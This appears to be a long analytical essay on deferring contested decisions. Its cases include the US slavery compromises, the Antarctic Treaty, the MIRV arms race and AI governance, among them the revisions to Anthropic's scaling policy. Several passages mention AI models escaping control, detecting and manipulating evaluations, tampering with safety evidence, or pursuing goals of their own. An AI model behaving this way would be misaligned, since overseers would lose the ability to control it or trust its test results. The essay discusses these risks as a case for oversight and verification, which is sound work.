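The first serious crisis began in 1819, when Missouri asked to join the Union as a slave state. Under the Missouri Compromise of 1820, Congress paired it with Maine, a free state, and banned slavery north of a line across the rest of the Louisiana Purchase, the land bought from France in 1803. This settled the question for the land the country then owned, but not for any it might acquire later.

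In 1836 the House adopted what opponents called the gag rule, which set aside petitions against slavery without discussion. Holmes (1988), in *Gag Rules or The Politics of Omission*, defends keeping divisive issues off the agenda because an open quarrel can permanently damage a group's ability to cooperate, and a group that avoids one can spend its time on problems it is able to solve. But such a silence probably works only if both sides want it, and a majority imposed this one. John Quincy Adams, a former president who had returned to Congress, fought the rule year after year. Northerners who cared little about slavery came to see it as an attack on their own right to petition, and the House abolished it on December 3, 1844 (Bill of Rights Institute, *John Quincy Adams and the Gag Rule*).

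The war with Mexico then brought in new land that the Missouri line did not cover. In the Compromise of 1850, Congress admitted California as a free state and let settlers in New Mexico and Utah decide about slavery themselves. It also gave slaveholders a harsher law for recovering people who had escaped to the North, which made the dispute visible in northern towns. Gideon Welles, later Lincoln's navy secretary, denounced the law as a "consolidating measure", meaning that it concentrated power in Washington (Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Causes of the Civil War*).

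The Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854 repealed the Missouri line and left the decision on slavery in those two territories to settlers as well. Armed groups from the North and the South moved into Kansas and fought over it, and opponents of the act founded the Republican Party. In 1857 the Supreme Court tried to end the argument by ruling in the Dred Scott case that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress had no power to keep slavery out of the territories. Keeping it out was the Republicans' main policy, so the ruling gave them another reason to win the presidency and change the court.

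Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 without carrying a southern state. He promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed. Weingast argues that this failed to reassure slaveholders because Lincoln might keep his word but could not bind the next president, and the Senate balance that would have restrained a president was gone. In early March 1861 Congress even passed a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred it from interfering with slavery in the states. Lincoln said he had no objection, but none of the seven states that had already seceded came back.

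### How well the commitment problem explains the Civil War

The population figures alone fit Powell's condition badly, because the North pulled ahead slowly over decades. Weingast's account, in which this slow growth led to a sudden shift in power, fits it better. As long as the Senate was balanced, the North's growth made little difference to national law on slavery. Once the balance broke, the slave states lost their veto in the Senate and their influence over the presidency within about ten years.

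Slaveholders also had evidence that promises to a weakening side do not last. In *and six hundred thousand men were dead*, Grossman (2004) cites the economic historian Robert Fogel on Britain's West Indian colonies, where planters had accepted emancipation in 1833 in return for compensation and other assurances. Southern slaveholders believed that Britain broke those assurances as soon as the planters lost their political influence.

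One problem with this explanation is that slavery still had strong legal protection in 1861. The fifteen slave states could have blocked any constitutional amendment until the Union had sixty states. Slaveholders had more reason to fear that buyers would gradually lose confidence in slavery's future than that an amendment would abolish it. The price of an enslaved person depended on what buyers expected the law to be decades later, so a hostile government could destroy much of the slaveholders' wealth without abolishing slavery.

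Grossman offers an explanation that does not need a commitment problem. He argues that slavery had become so important to both sides, and both were so optimistic about a war, that no compromise could satisfy them. In his model a compromise exists only if

C_N/A_N + C_S/A_S ≥ Q_N + Q_S − 1,

where, for North and South, C is the expected cost of fighting, A is the importance of the dispute, and Q is the side's own estimate of its chance of winning. Suppose each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance. The right side is then 0.4. If each expects a war to cost 30 and has 100 at stake, the left side is 0.6 and they can compromise. If the stakes double to 200, the left side falls to 0.3 and they cannot.

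Under either explanation, delay made the dispute more dangerous. Weingast's explanation depends on the shift in power, and Grossman's on rising stakes. The stakes rose as the enslaved population, whose labour southern wealth depended on, grew more than fivefold between 1790 and 1860. Power shifted in the same decades, so the history does not show which explanation is right.

The northern states settled their disputes over slavery earlier, but they are an imperfect comparison because those disputes were easier to settle. Between 1780 and 1804, most of these states abolished slavery or passed laws to end it gradually, and none had to fight a war to do so. But in 1790 enslaved people made up about 6 percent of New York's population, compared with 43 percent of South Carolina's.

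The traditional estimate of deaths in the Civil War is about 620,000. In 2011 the historian J. David Hacker raised it to about 750,000. In 2024 Joan Barceló, Jeffrey Jensen and colleagues used complete census records to estimate about 698,000, which happens to be almost exactly the number of people enslaved in the United States in 1790.

### Would an early showdown have been better?

If northern delegates had insisted on ending slavery in 1787, at least South Carolina and Georgia would probably have refused to join the Union. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2011) describes slavery as the real interest that the founders had to accommodate to create a lasting union of North and South. Insisting on abolition in 1787 might therefore have produced a separate slaveholding country instead.

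According to the Cleveland Civil War Roundtable's *Making a Covenant with Death*, followers of the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison thought an independent South could not have kept slavery going, because it lacked the people, industry and arms to catch fugitives and put down rebellions without northern help. This is more plausible for 1787 than for 1860, when cotton had made the South rich enough to fight for four years. It is doubtful even for 1787, because slaveholders in Brazil kept slavery until 1888 without a partner like the North.

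Delay also changed who would win, because by 1861 the North had the factories, railways and population to defeat the South, which it had lacked in 1787. Fogel, whom Grossman also cites on this, argues that letting the Confederacy leave peacefully in 1861 would only have postponed the war to a time that favoured the South. An earlier confrontation might well have avoided hundreds of thousands of deaths in battle and camp, but nobody can show that it would have freed any enslaved people sooner.

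Enslaved people suffered from the delay and had no vote on it. Adding up the censuses from 1790 to 1860 gives roughly 136 million years of life spent in slavery. The Constitution counted each enslaved person as three-fifths of a free person in allotting House seats, which gave extra power to the states that enslaved them. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania objected at the Constitutional Convention, in remarks that Liberty Fund reproduces: "Are they men? Then make them citizens, and let them vote."

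For slavery, the cost of resolution would include the soldiers killed and the plantations ruined but leave out most of the harm, because enslaved people were not parties to any of the settlements. The politicians who agreed to each compromise would surely have found it less attractive if they had suffered the harm of waiting themselves.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The commitment problem arises when both sides can see which of them is growing stronger. If neither can tell, they may find it easier to reach an agreement early than late.

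Two delegates made this argument in 1787, when the Constitutional Convention was considering whether to let Congress set the rule for allotting House seats. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts said the question perplexed the delegates even though they were "comparatively so little biased by local views", and asked how later legislators "under the full bias of those views" could hope to settle it (Teaching American History's *The Three-Fifths Clause Revisited*). George Mason of Virginia thought that the harder the question was, the less willing the Convention should be to leave it to Congress (Teaching American History's *Wednesday, July 11*). Later legislators may know more about the policy, as Ginsburg and Dixon argue, but they also know more about which of their own voters will gain from it.

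In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued more generally that people have a reason to choose a rule that works tolerably well for everybody when they don't know what position they will hold under it.

Suppose two developers are racing, and a proposed safety rule would leave the eventual leader 10 units worse off and the other 14 units better off. A developer that thinks it has an even chance of leading expects to gain 0.5 × 14 − 0.5 × 10 = 2 units, so it supports the rule. A developer that puts its chance at 60 percent expects to lose 0.4 units, so it opposes the rule. The break-even chance is about 58 percent. If both are a little overconfident and each puts its chance at 60 percent, both will oppose a rule that would leave them better off on average.

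Uncertainty makes a rule easier to adopt but not easier to keep, because once one developer is ahead, it can save 10 by abandoning the rule. Even the census clause had this problem. The 1920 census showed that more than half of Americans lived in towns and cities, and members of Congress from rural areas stood to lose seats. Congress did not reallocate House seats until after the next census, ten years later. An early agreement is therefore worth much more if it is binding than if it is voluntary, because only a binding rule gives the eventual leader a reason to keep following it.

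### The United States and China

Recent writing on AI applies Fearon's theory to countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that no coalition could check, if it alone built superintelligence. A treaty signed beforehand would not restrain a country with that advantage, so its rivals might attack before it gained one. The essay calls this pre-emptive war, but in Fearon's terms it would be preventive, because the rivals would be attacking to stop a future shift in power rather than to gain the advantage of striking first.

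In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a similar argument. They expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems close to giving that rival dominance, and they think this threat could deter countries from seeking dominance.

Under Powell's condition, sabotage seems much more likely than open war. A nuclear war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, so no shift in power would justify fighting one. If a cyberattack on a data centre would destroy only 5 percent, a change of little more than 0.05 in the odds could justify it. But sabotage doesn't fit the model completely, because its results aren't permanent. The rival can rebuild, so the attacker gains time and may face the same decision again a year later. Sabotage could also escalate into a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

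The essay proposes two remedies, greater openness and better ways for countries to bind themselves. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not what runs inside it. According to the essay, better shared knowledge would probably reduce the risk of war, although a country might be alarmed by what it learned. Openness could also reveal which country was ahead, and so remove the uncertainty that makes a rule acceptable to both. This is a reason to agree on limits before setting up detailed measurement, although neither government is likely to accept limits it cannot check.

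One proposed way to bind a country is to train its most powerful AI to refuse to help overpower others. A rival could rely on this only if it could inspect the training and be sure nobody would retrain the model afterwards. Fearon's remedy of giving up some strength is easier to verify. For instance, the leading country could let others own part of its computing capacity. However, a government that believes it is winning would agree to this only if it were very worried about sabotage.

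In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that any such agreement is possible in advance. The United States already hosts most frontier development and controls much of the chip supply, so it needs little from other governments on AI. Inspection would expose secrets that both powers increasingly guard. Governments also disagree about how much AI matters, and they change their minds faster than diplomats can finish a treaty.

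Leicht's example is the EU AI Act, which began as a technical law about products. Officials worked out compromises on that basis, but when AI became a prominent economic and political issue, ministers and heads of government took over, reopened the compromises, and almost let the act fail. It did not help much that the officials had negotiated before knowing who would win, because they also did not know how much was at stake, and their superiors felt no obligation to honour a deal made without that knowledge.

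Leicht therefore recommends preparing narrow agreements that governments could adopt after a shock, but concedes that waiting until everyone sees clearly may mean acting too late. Commitment problems are another reason for concern, because by the time both governments understand the stakes, they may also know which of them is ahead, and the leader will have less reason to sign.

It is unclear whether the United States and China now resemble the uncertain developers or the overconfident ones. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests confidence. If China's leaders are equally confident, each side will expect a limit to keep it from winning, and at least one of them will be wrong.

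### Governments and AI companies

Within a country, a legislature can solve the commitment problem by turning a promise into law that courts can enforce. Without such a law, a company that pulled far ahead could drop the outside audits it promised in September's White House accord. If legislators expect the companies to have more influence in three years, they have a good reason to make the promise binding now.

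The companies may not be the rising side, though. Their revenue and investment have grown enormously, but their election spending has gone badly and most voters want stricter rules. A company that expected to lose influence would want a mild federal law soon, before a less friendly Congress could write a harsher one. Powell lists this among the situations his condition covers, citing Rui de Figueiredo's work on groups that protect a policy from their political opponents while they have the chance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals to combine federal safety duties with limits on state law are consistent with this motive, but equally consistent with wanting to deal with one set of rules instead of four.

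Trading state laws for federal duties is risky for the states because one Congress cannot bind the next. A state loses its law as soon as Congress overrides it, but a later Congress could repeal the federal duties, or a later administration could decline to enforce them. Legislators could reduce this risk by providing that preemption ends if the federal duties do, though a later Congress could repeal that provision too.

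Companies have reason to distrust governments too, as the use of export controls against Anthropic in June suggests. A developer that gives inspectors full access cannot be sure how a future administration will use the information. Limits on how officials may use it would make disclosure safer and might persuade some companies to accept inspection earlier.

### Where the comparison fails

In Fearon's model the two sides divide a fixed prize, so whatever one gains the other loses. With frontier AI both sides may lose, because a model that escaped control could harm the country or company that built it as badly as it harmed any rival. Even a confident leader might therefore want a limit, whereas slaveholders in 1860 had no comparable interest in restricting slavery. This difference favours agreement, but only to the extent that the leaders believe the danger is real.

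Shifts in power are also harder to see with AI. Southern politicians learned from the census every ten years how far behind they had fallen. Nobody publishes such a count for AI, and a secret breakthrough could change the balance within months. That would leave less time to adjust a bargain gradually, as Congress did for half a century by admitting free and slave states in pairs.

Lawsuits and lobbying over AI rules do much less harm than war or secession, and a company that loses in court can appeal or try again in the next Congress. By Powell's condition, fights that do less harm should break out over smaller shifts in power, so these disputes can be expected even if the sides are not far apart.

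Unlike enslaved Americans, adults in the United States today who could be harmed by waiting can vote for candidates who want stricter rules. People in most other countries would be exposed to the same accidents and attacks, but they have no vote in the United States or China.

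## Whether the parties may improve their positions while they wait

A side that is growing stronger gains from a delay only if it may keep growing during it. Parties that postpone a dispute can therefore also try to freeze their positions. In 1959 twelve governments postponed deciding who owns Antarctica and agreed that nothing anyone did there in the meantime would affect the decision. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missile launchers but postponed any limit on how many warheads each missile could carry, and both kept adding warheads well into the 1980s.

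### How the Antarctic Treaty froze seven claims

By the 1940s Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway all claimed parts of Antarctica, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. Under international law, evidence that a government administered a place strengthened its claim, so the rivals opened post offices, appointed magistrates and put up huts. In 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay. A year later British marines dismantled Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island.

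Suppose two countries each have an even chance of getting territory worth 100, and a base costing 4 raises a country's chance by 10 percentage points. Each country gains by building, since the base costs 4 and adds 10 to its expected gain. If both build, their chances return to even and each has wasted 4.

Article IV of the treaty removes the 10 points. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A country that signs also gives up no existing claim and recognises nobody else's, so every government could join without conceding anything.

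A military base in Antarctica would be useful even if it had no legal effect, and other articles of the Antarctic Treaty address this. Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may support scientific work. Article V bans nuclear explosions. Article VII lets countries with a vote in the treaty system send observers to any station at any time.

The arrangement has lasted more than sixty years, and no country has made a new claim. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but the fighting stayed north of the treaty area and both countries remained in the treaty. Governments have not entirely stopped trying to improve their positions. Apparently to strengthen its claim, Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where she gave birth in January 1978. A country that joins later gets a vote only if it does substantial research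 in Antarctica, so a new station can still increase its influence, though it cannot gain territory that way.

The Antarctic Treaty did not mention mining. After the oil shock of 1973, governments became interested in Antarctic minerals, and in 1977 the treaty's voting members agreed to hold off while they worked out rules. In 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under supervision. Australia and France refused to ratify it the next year, and it could not take effect without them. In 1991 the members agreed to ban mining, and the ban took effect in 1998. The ban was stricter than the convention, yet adapting to it cost almost nothing because nobody had opened a mine.

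Recent tensions in Antarctica are mostly about resources. A Russian state company has carried out seismic surveys in the Weddell Sea that Russia calls science and British critics call prospecting for oil. China opened its fifth station in 2024. China and Russia have blocked new marine reserves for years because decisions require consensus. In 2024 the members of the fisheries commission also failed to renew a rule that spread the catch of krill, a small crustacean, across different areas.

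### Low stakes as an explanation

Antarctica may have stayed calm because there was little worth fighting over. It had no native population, and nobody had found minerals that were profitable to extract. This would also explain why cooperation is weakest over krill, one of the few Antarctic resources that companies harvest.

Low stakes did not prevent the confrontations of 1952 and 1953, though. The Spratly Islands, which also had no permanent population, are a useful comparison. In 2002 China and the Southeast Asian states signed a declaration promising restraint there, including not settling people on empty reefs. The declaration was not binding and had no equivalent of Article IV, and China later built islands there anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the Spratlys lie near busy shipping lanes and much closer to the countries that claim them.

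The freeze and the low stakes probably reinforced each other. Governments accepted Article IV because they were giving up little, and the article then kept them from building up interests that would have raised the stakes. Nobody knows whether the freeze would hold if someone found a cheap way to extract Antarctic oil.

### The warheads that SALT I left out

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States developed the technology partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and first tested it in flight in August 1968. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to halt such weapons.

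That month, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States proposed banning the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed banning their production and deployment but allowing tests. The American proposal would have stopped the Soviet Union before its first MIRV test. Under its own proposal, the Soviet Union could have caught up, and satellites could not have verified the ban on production. Neither side accepted the other's terms.

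The United States put its first MIRVed land missiles into service in June 1970 and its first on submarines the next year. SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not restrict MIRVs. A companion treaty removed much of the original reason for MIRVs by tightly limiting missile defences, but the American programme continued. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them around 1975.

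| Missile force | Launchers | Warheads that could be aimed separately |
|---|---|---|
| American, land and sea, early 1970 | 1,710 | about 1,710 |
| American, land and sea, late 1970s | 1,710 | about 7,270 |
| Soviet, land only, 1972 | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |
| Soviet, land only, mid-1980s | about 1,400 | about 6,420 |

The American total of 7,274 missile warheads consisted of three on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles, and one on each of 664 older missiles. By September 1990, counting bombers as well, the United States declared 10,563 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union 10,271.

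MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Aiming two warheads at each of America's 1,054 missile silos would take 2,108 single-warhead missiles, more than either side had on land, but only 211 missiles carrying ten warheads each. A Department of Defense history also says that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could threaten the Minuteman force.

Satellites could count silos but could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Flight tests were much easier to observe, so a ban on tests could have restrained the whole technology, because no general would rely on an untested weapon. After a successful test, a country could secretly load extra warheads onto existing missiles.

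Negotiators later found ways around this. SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, counted every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as carrying them. START I, in force from 1994, let inspectors look at the front of a missile and count its warheads. Checking became possible again, but only after Moscow accepted the inspections on its soil that it had refused in 1970, and by then there were thousands more warheads to count.

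In January 1993 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia tied its ratification to the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II the next day, and the ban never took effect.

### Was a ban on MIRVs ever possible?

In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog on nuclear policy, argues that this was less than candid because Kissinger and the other main participants knew that warhead numbers would soar. By then, the best limit Kissinger could get was the ceiling set at Vladivostok that year, 1,320 MIRVed missile launchers on each side. Critics in the administration and Congress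 objected even to that.

Kissinger later gave a fuller defence in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. President Johnson had made the original decision, and MIRVs were the only new offensive weapon with funding during the Vietnam War, when the Soviet missile force was growing fast. American officials also doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten their own. According to Kissinger, the Soviet negotiators ignored hints that Washington would discuss a ban.

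Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, remembered this differently. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2009) reproduces, he says the Americans hid their lack of interest behind a demand for inspections that they knew Moscow would refuse. The blog adds that the conditions were harsher than he recalled and included dismantling early-warning radars. In an interview archived by the broadcaster WGBH, another observer of the talks reports that senior Soviet officials thought their government would have accepted a test ban, even though only the United States had flown a MIRV.

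These recollections cannot settle the matter, since each comes from someone with a reputation or a cause to defend. If Kissinger was right about Moscow, postponing the issue lost nothing, because no agreement was available. The Soviet counterproposal, which protected the freedom to test, gives this view some support. A test ban in 1970 would have frozen an American lead, so Moscow had good reason to reject one. A freeze before August 1968 would have treated the two countries equally, because neither had yet tested a MIRV.

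American officials could have learned more by delaying the deployment of MIRVs, missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads, than by delaying negotiations over them. The Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* recounts that Nixon and Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority but misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own. By 1973 Kissinger was seeking limits on Soviet MIRVs from a worse bargaining position than in 1970.

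### Separating the freeze from the checking

Antarctica had both a freeze and reliable inspection, while the MIRV dispute soon had neither. Two other agreements help to separate the effects of a freeze from those of inspection. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships but not the number of cruisers, which are smaller warships. Navies responded by building cruisers, and talks to limit them collapsed in 1927. But a cruiser is hard to hide, so the United States, Britain and Japan could still agree on limits in 1930. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons outright but provided no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme.

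| Agreement | Were positions frozen? | Could outsiders check later? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Yes | Yes | No new claims |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 (cruisers) | No | Yes | A building race, then limits after eight years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | On paper | No | Secret Soviet expansion |
| SALT I, 1972 (warheads) | No | Not without inspectors | An arms race and a failed ban |

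Four selected cases can't establish a rule, and they differ in many other ways. The stakes in Antarctica were far lower than in the arms race, and the cruiser limits lasted only until the late 1930s. Still, the cases suggest that the ability to check compliance matters more if only one of the two is available. The navies lost time and money but could still agree, whereas the biological weapons ban gave the side that broke it an advantage over those that obeyed.

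### Have safety pledges held AI companies still?

No government has stopped AI developers from improving their positions while it decides on rules. Some companies have promised to make further progress conditional on better safeguards, which might have partly had this effect. Anthropic published the first such promise, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For example, a model able to help people make biological weapons would require stronger protection against misuse and theft.

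Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. But Anthropic's promise allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by foreign governments, for instance, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

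Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently claim they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company hoped, in a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

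These reasons reflect a collective action problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost any voluntary freeze in a competitive industry.

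The timing suggests another difficulty, because Anthropic changed its promise just as it was about to matter, whatever its motive. Under the old policy, if a model could replace an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had controlled the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later the company removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

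Williams and Freund describe an incentive that could produce this result in any company. If passing a threshold brings heavy burdens, the company has a reason not to declare that it has passed. They conclude that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one nobody would follow, though they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the revision, argues that people should judge each change on its merits, because mistakes will stay in a policy if everyone is afraid to correct it.

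Both sides have a point. A company learning how to manage a new risk needs to be able to revise its rules, but a rival or a legislature deciding whether it can safely wait needs to know that the company won't change them.

Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. It will hold back a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors, until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will do the same if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. It does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, where a freeze would be most useful and hardest for one company to sustain.

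Anthropic later treated the higher threshold as already reached in a filing of November 10, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays Gizmodo. On November 30 the company paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed early training of the next one by six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before staff use a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic said that no particular security or safety problem had prompted the delay and that it was moving technical staff to safety work.

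Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause, but it paused anyway, at some expense, less than two weeks after listing its shares. This is better evidence of restraint than a written promise. But six weeks is a short time, Anthropic can end the pause when it likes, and nothing stopped its competitors from training in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and asks for legislation that would set speed limits for everyone.

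The pledges have had real effects. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against misuse, and California, New York and the EU now require the kind of frameworks that companies first adopted voluntarily. But none of this prevented the companies' positions from changing while governments deliberated.

### Could an Article IV work for AI?

A legislature could imitate Article IV by announcing that nothing developers build during the wait will earn them an exemption from the eventual rule. Developers would then have less reason to rush models out before a deadline to keep them under the old terms. They would also find it harder to argue later that their investments entitled them to softer treatment.

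Such a clause would remove much less of the reward for AI than it did in Antarctica. Sovereignty is a legal status, so the treaty's members could make a base worthless as evidence of ownership by agreeing to ignore it. A powerful AI model is useful to its owner regardless of its legal status. The MIRV dispute is a closer comparison, because extra warheads were dangerous whether or not anyone recognised them.

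Freezing AI would therefore require limits on the work itself, and the choice of what to limit would matter. SALT I counted launchers because satellites could see them, and both countries expanded what the agreement did not count. A cap on training computation might similarly lead developers to seek gains from better training methods or longer reasoning, as in o1-mini.

### Whether anyone can still check in five years

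The largest training runs are currently hard to hide because they need huge data centres and chips from a very concentrated supply chain (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest run might use 2 × 10^29 operations and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

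Belfield also says that developers would undermine these checks if they found much more efficient algorithms or learned to spread a training run over many smaller sites. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate continued for four years, the computation needed would halve six times. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would then need about 1.6 × 10^24, and a cluster one sixty-fourth the size could train it in the same time.

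The effect of waiting depends on what the rule is meant to do. If governments want to supervise whoever is building the most powerful model, they may be able to find that developer for many years, because the leaders will probably keep using the biggest data centres. If they want to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, the job gets harder each year, as more companies and eventually small groups can afford to build one. Postponing the second kind of rule is therefore riskier.

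A further problem is that models can be copied. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. Vermeer thinks a system like the one for governing nuclear technology could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Since nobody can recall a copied model, such a system would have to control the model before anyone published or stole it.

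Some verification tools also take time to spread. Belfield discusses giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording it in a registry and sending it coded challenges that reveal whether it is in use. Chips sold before such a scheme begins might escape it. This loss would not last as long as the one over MIRVs, because companies replace their chips every few years and even a late registry would eventually cover most chips in use.

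Tests of the models could also become less reliable. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It also says that highly capable models might do much of the research behind safety assessments, so assessors would have to consider whether a model had tampered with the evidence.

Inspectors inside a company may make up for some of this, as inspectors did for MIRVs under START I. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Evaluators present during training can see how a company builds a model, which they could not learn from satellites or later tests. But companies grant this access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

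An inspector who arrives at a data centre in 2030 could count its chips but, even with full access, could not find out what they had trained in 2027 unless somebody had kept the logs. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work, but describes this as a public goal and not a hard commitment.

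## Deadlines, interim rules and who decides

In May 2017 Taiwan's constitutional court ruled that the civil code violated the constitution because it did not let same-sex couples marry. The judges left the details to parliament and gave it two years. If parliament passed nothing by May 24, 2019, same-sex couples would be able to register their marriages under the existing code. In a November 2018 referendum, most voters opposed changing the code's definition of marriage, but parliament still passed a separate marriage law on May 17, 2019, a week before the deadline.

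The judges had decided who would settle the details, what the deadline was, which rules would apply until then and what would happen if nobody acted. They had also settled the principle, which left parliament the easier part. Politicians who postpone a dispute usually decide fewer of these things, often because they disagree about them too.

### Constitutions that waited for laws

Iraq's drafters named a decision maker in 2005, but this did not ensure prompt decisions. The United States pressed them to finish quickly, although the main factions had not agreed and Sunni parties had boycotted the previous election. Ginsburg and Dixon, writing in 2011, recount that the drafters left the design of elections and much of the scheme for sharing oil revenue to parliament, which passed no basic election law until 2009 and had still passed no national oil law. The deferral probably also raised the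 stakes of each election, because the winners would write the missing laws. This may be one reason Iraqi politicians took nine months to form a government after the 2010 election.

Kurdish leaders passed an oil law for their own region in 2007 without waiting for Baghdad. They were already signing contracts with foreign companies by then, and many more contracts followed. Iraq's supreme court struck the law down in 2022, and a dispute over exports through Turkey kept the region's pipeline shut from March 2023 to September 2025. Anyone who negotiates a federal oil law now has to deal with those contracts and rulings as well as the question the drafters left open.

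The drafters did set a deadline for revising the constitution itself. A parliamentary committee was to start work immediately and propose amendments within four months. Parliament took nearly a year to form the committee, and its proposals then stalled. Nobody was penalized for missing the deadline, and four months was too short for the factions to change their minds. Ginsburg and Dixon conclude that an early review can just postpone the effort of reaching agreement.

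A review can also come too late. Canadians argued bitterly in 1982 over a clause that lets legislatures override some constitutional rights. By 2006, when Prime Minister Paul Martin proposed to stop the federal government from using it, Ginsburg and Dixon found that most people regarded it as part of the system and few supported the change. (Quebec and Alberta have since used the clause several times, and Canadians are arguing about it again.)

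Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed political parties but left the rules for them to a later law, which never came into force. Historians usually blame the king, who did not sign the bill parliament had passed. Without parties, members of parliament had little reason to cooperate, and Ginsburg and Dixon think the resulting gridlock helped lead to the coup of 1973. The coup had other causes, including a famine and the ambitions of the king's cousin, who led it. Still, the case shows why naming a decision maker achieves little if somebody else can block the decision without consequences.

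Brazil's Congress wrote the 1988 constitution but left much of it to later legislation. One observer calculated that putting it into effect would take 314 new laws and 56 complementary acts. No party has won a majority in Congress since, and many of the laws were never passed. For instance, the constitution capped real interest rates at 12 percent, but the supreme court ruled in 1991 that the cap needed a further law to take effect. Congress never passed one, and it deleted the clause in 2003. The constitution also gave public employees the right to strike, but no law governed how they could use it. In 2007 the court ruled that the rules for private companies would apply until Congress passed one.

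The same drafters disagreed about whether Brazil should have a president or a parliamentary government. They chose a president and promised voters a plebiscite after five years. The vote took place in April 1993, and Brazilians kept the presidential system. This deferral had a date and a decision maker that no faction in Congress could easily block. Holding one vote was also much simpler than writing hundreds of laws, so the date may not fully explain why the question was settled.

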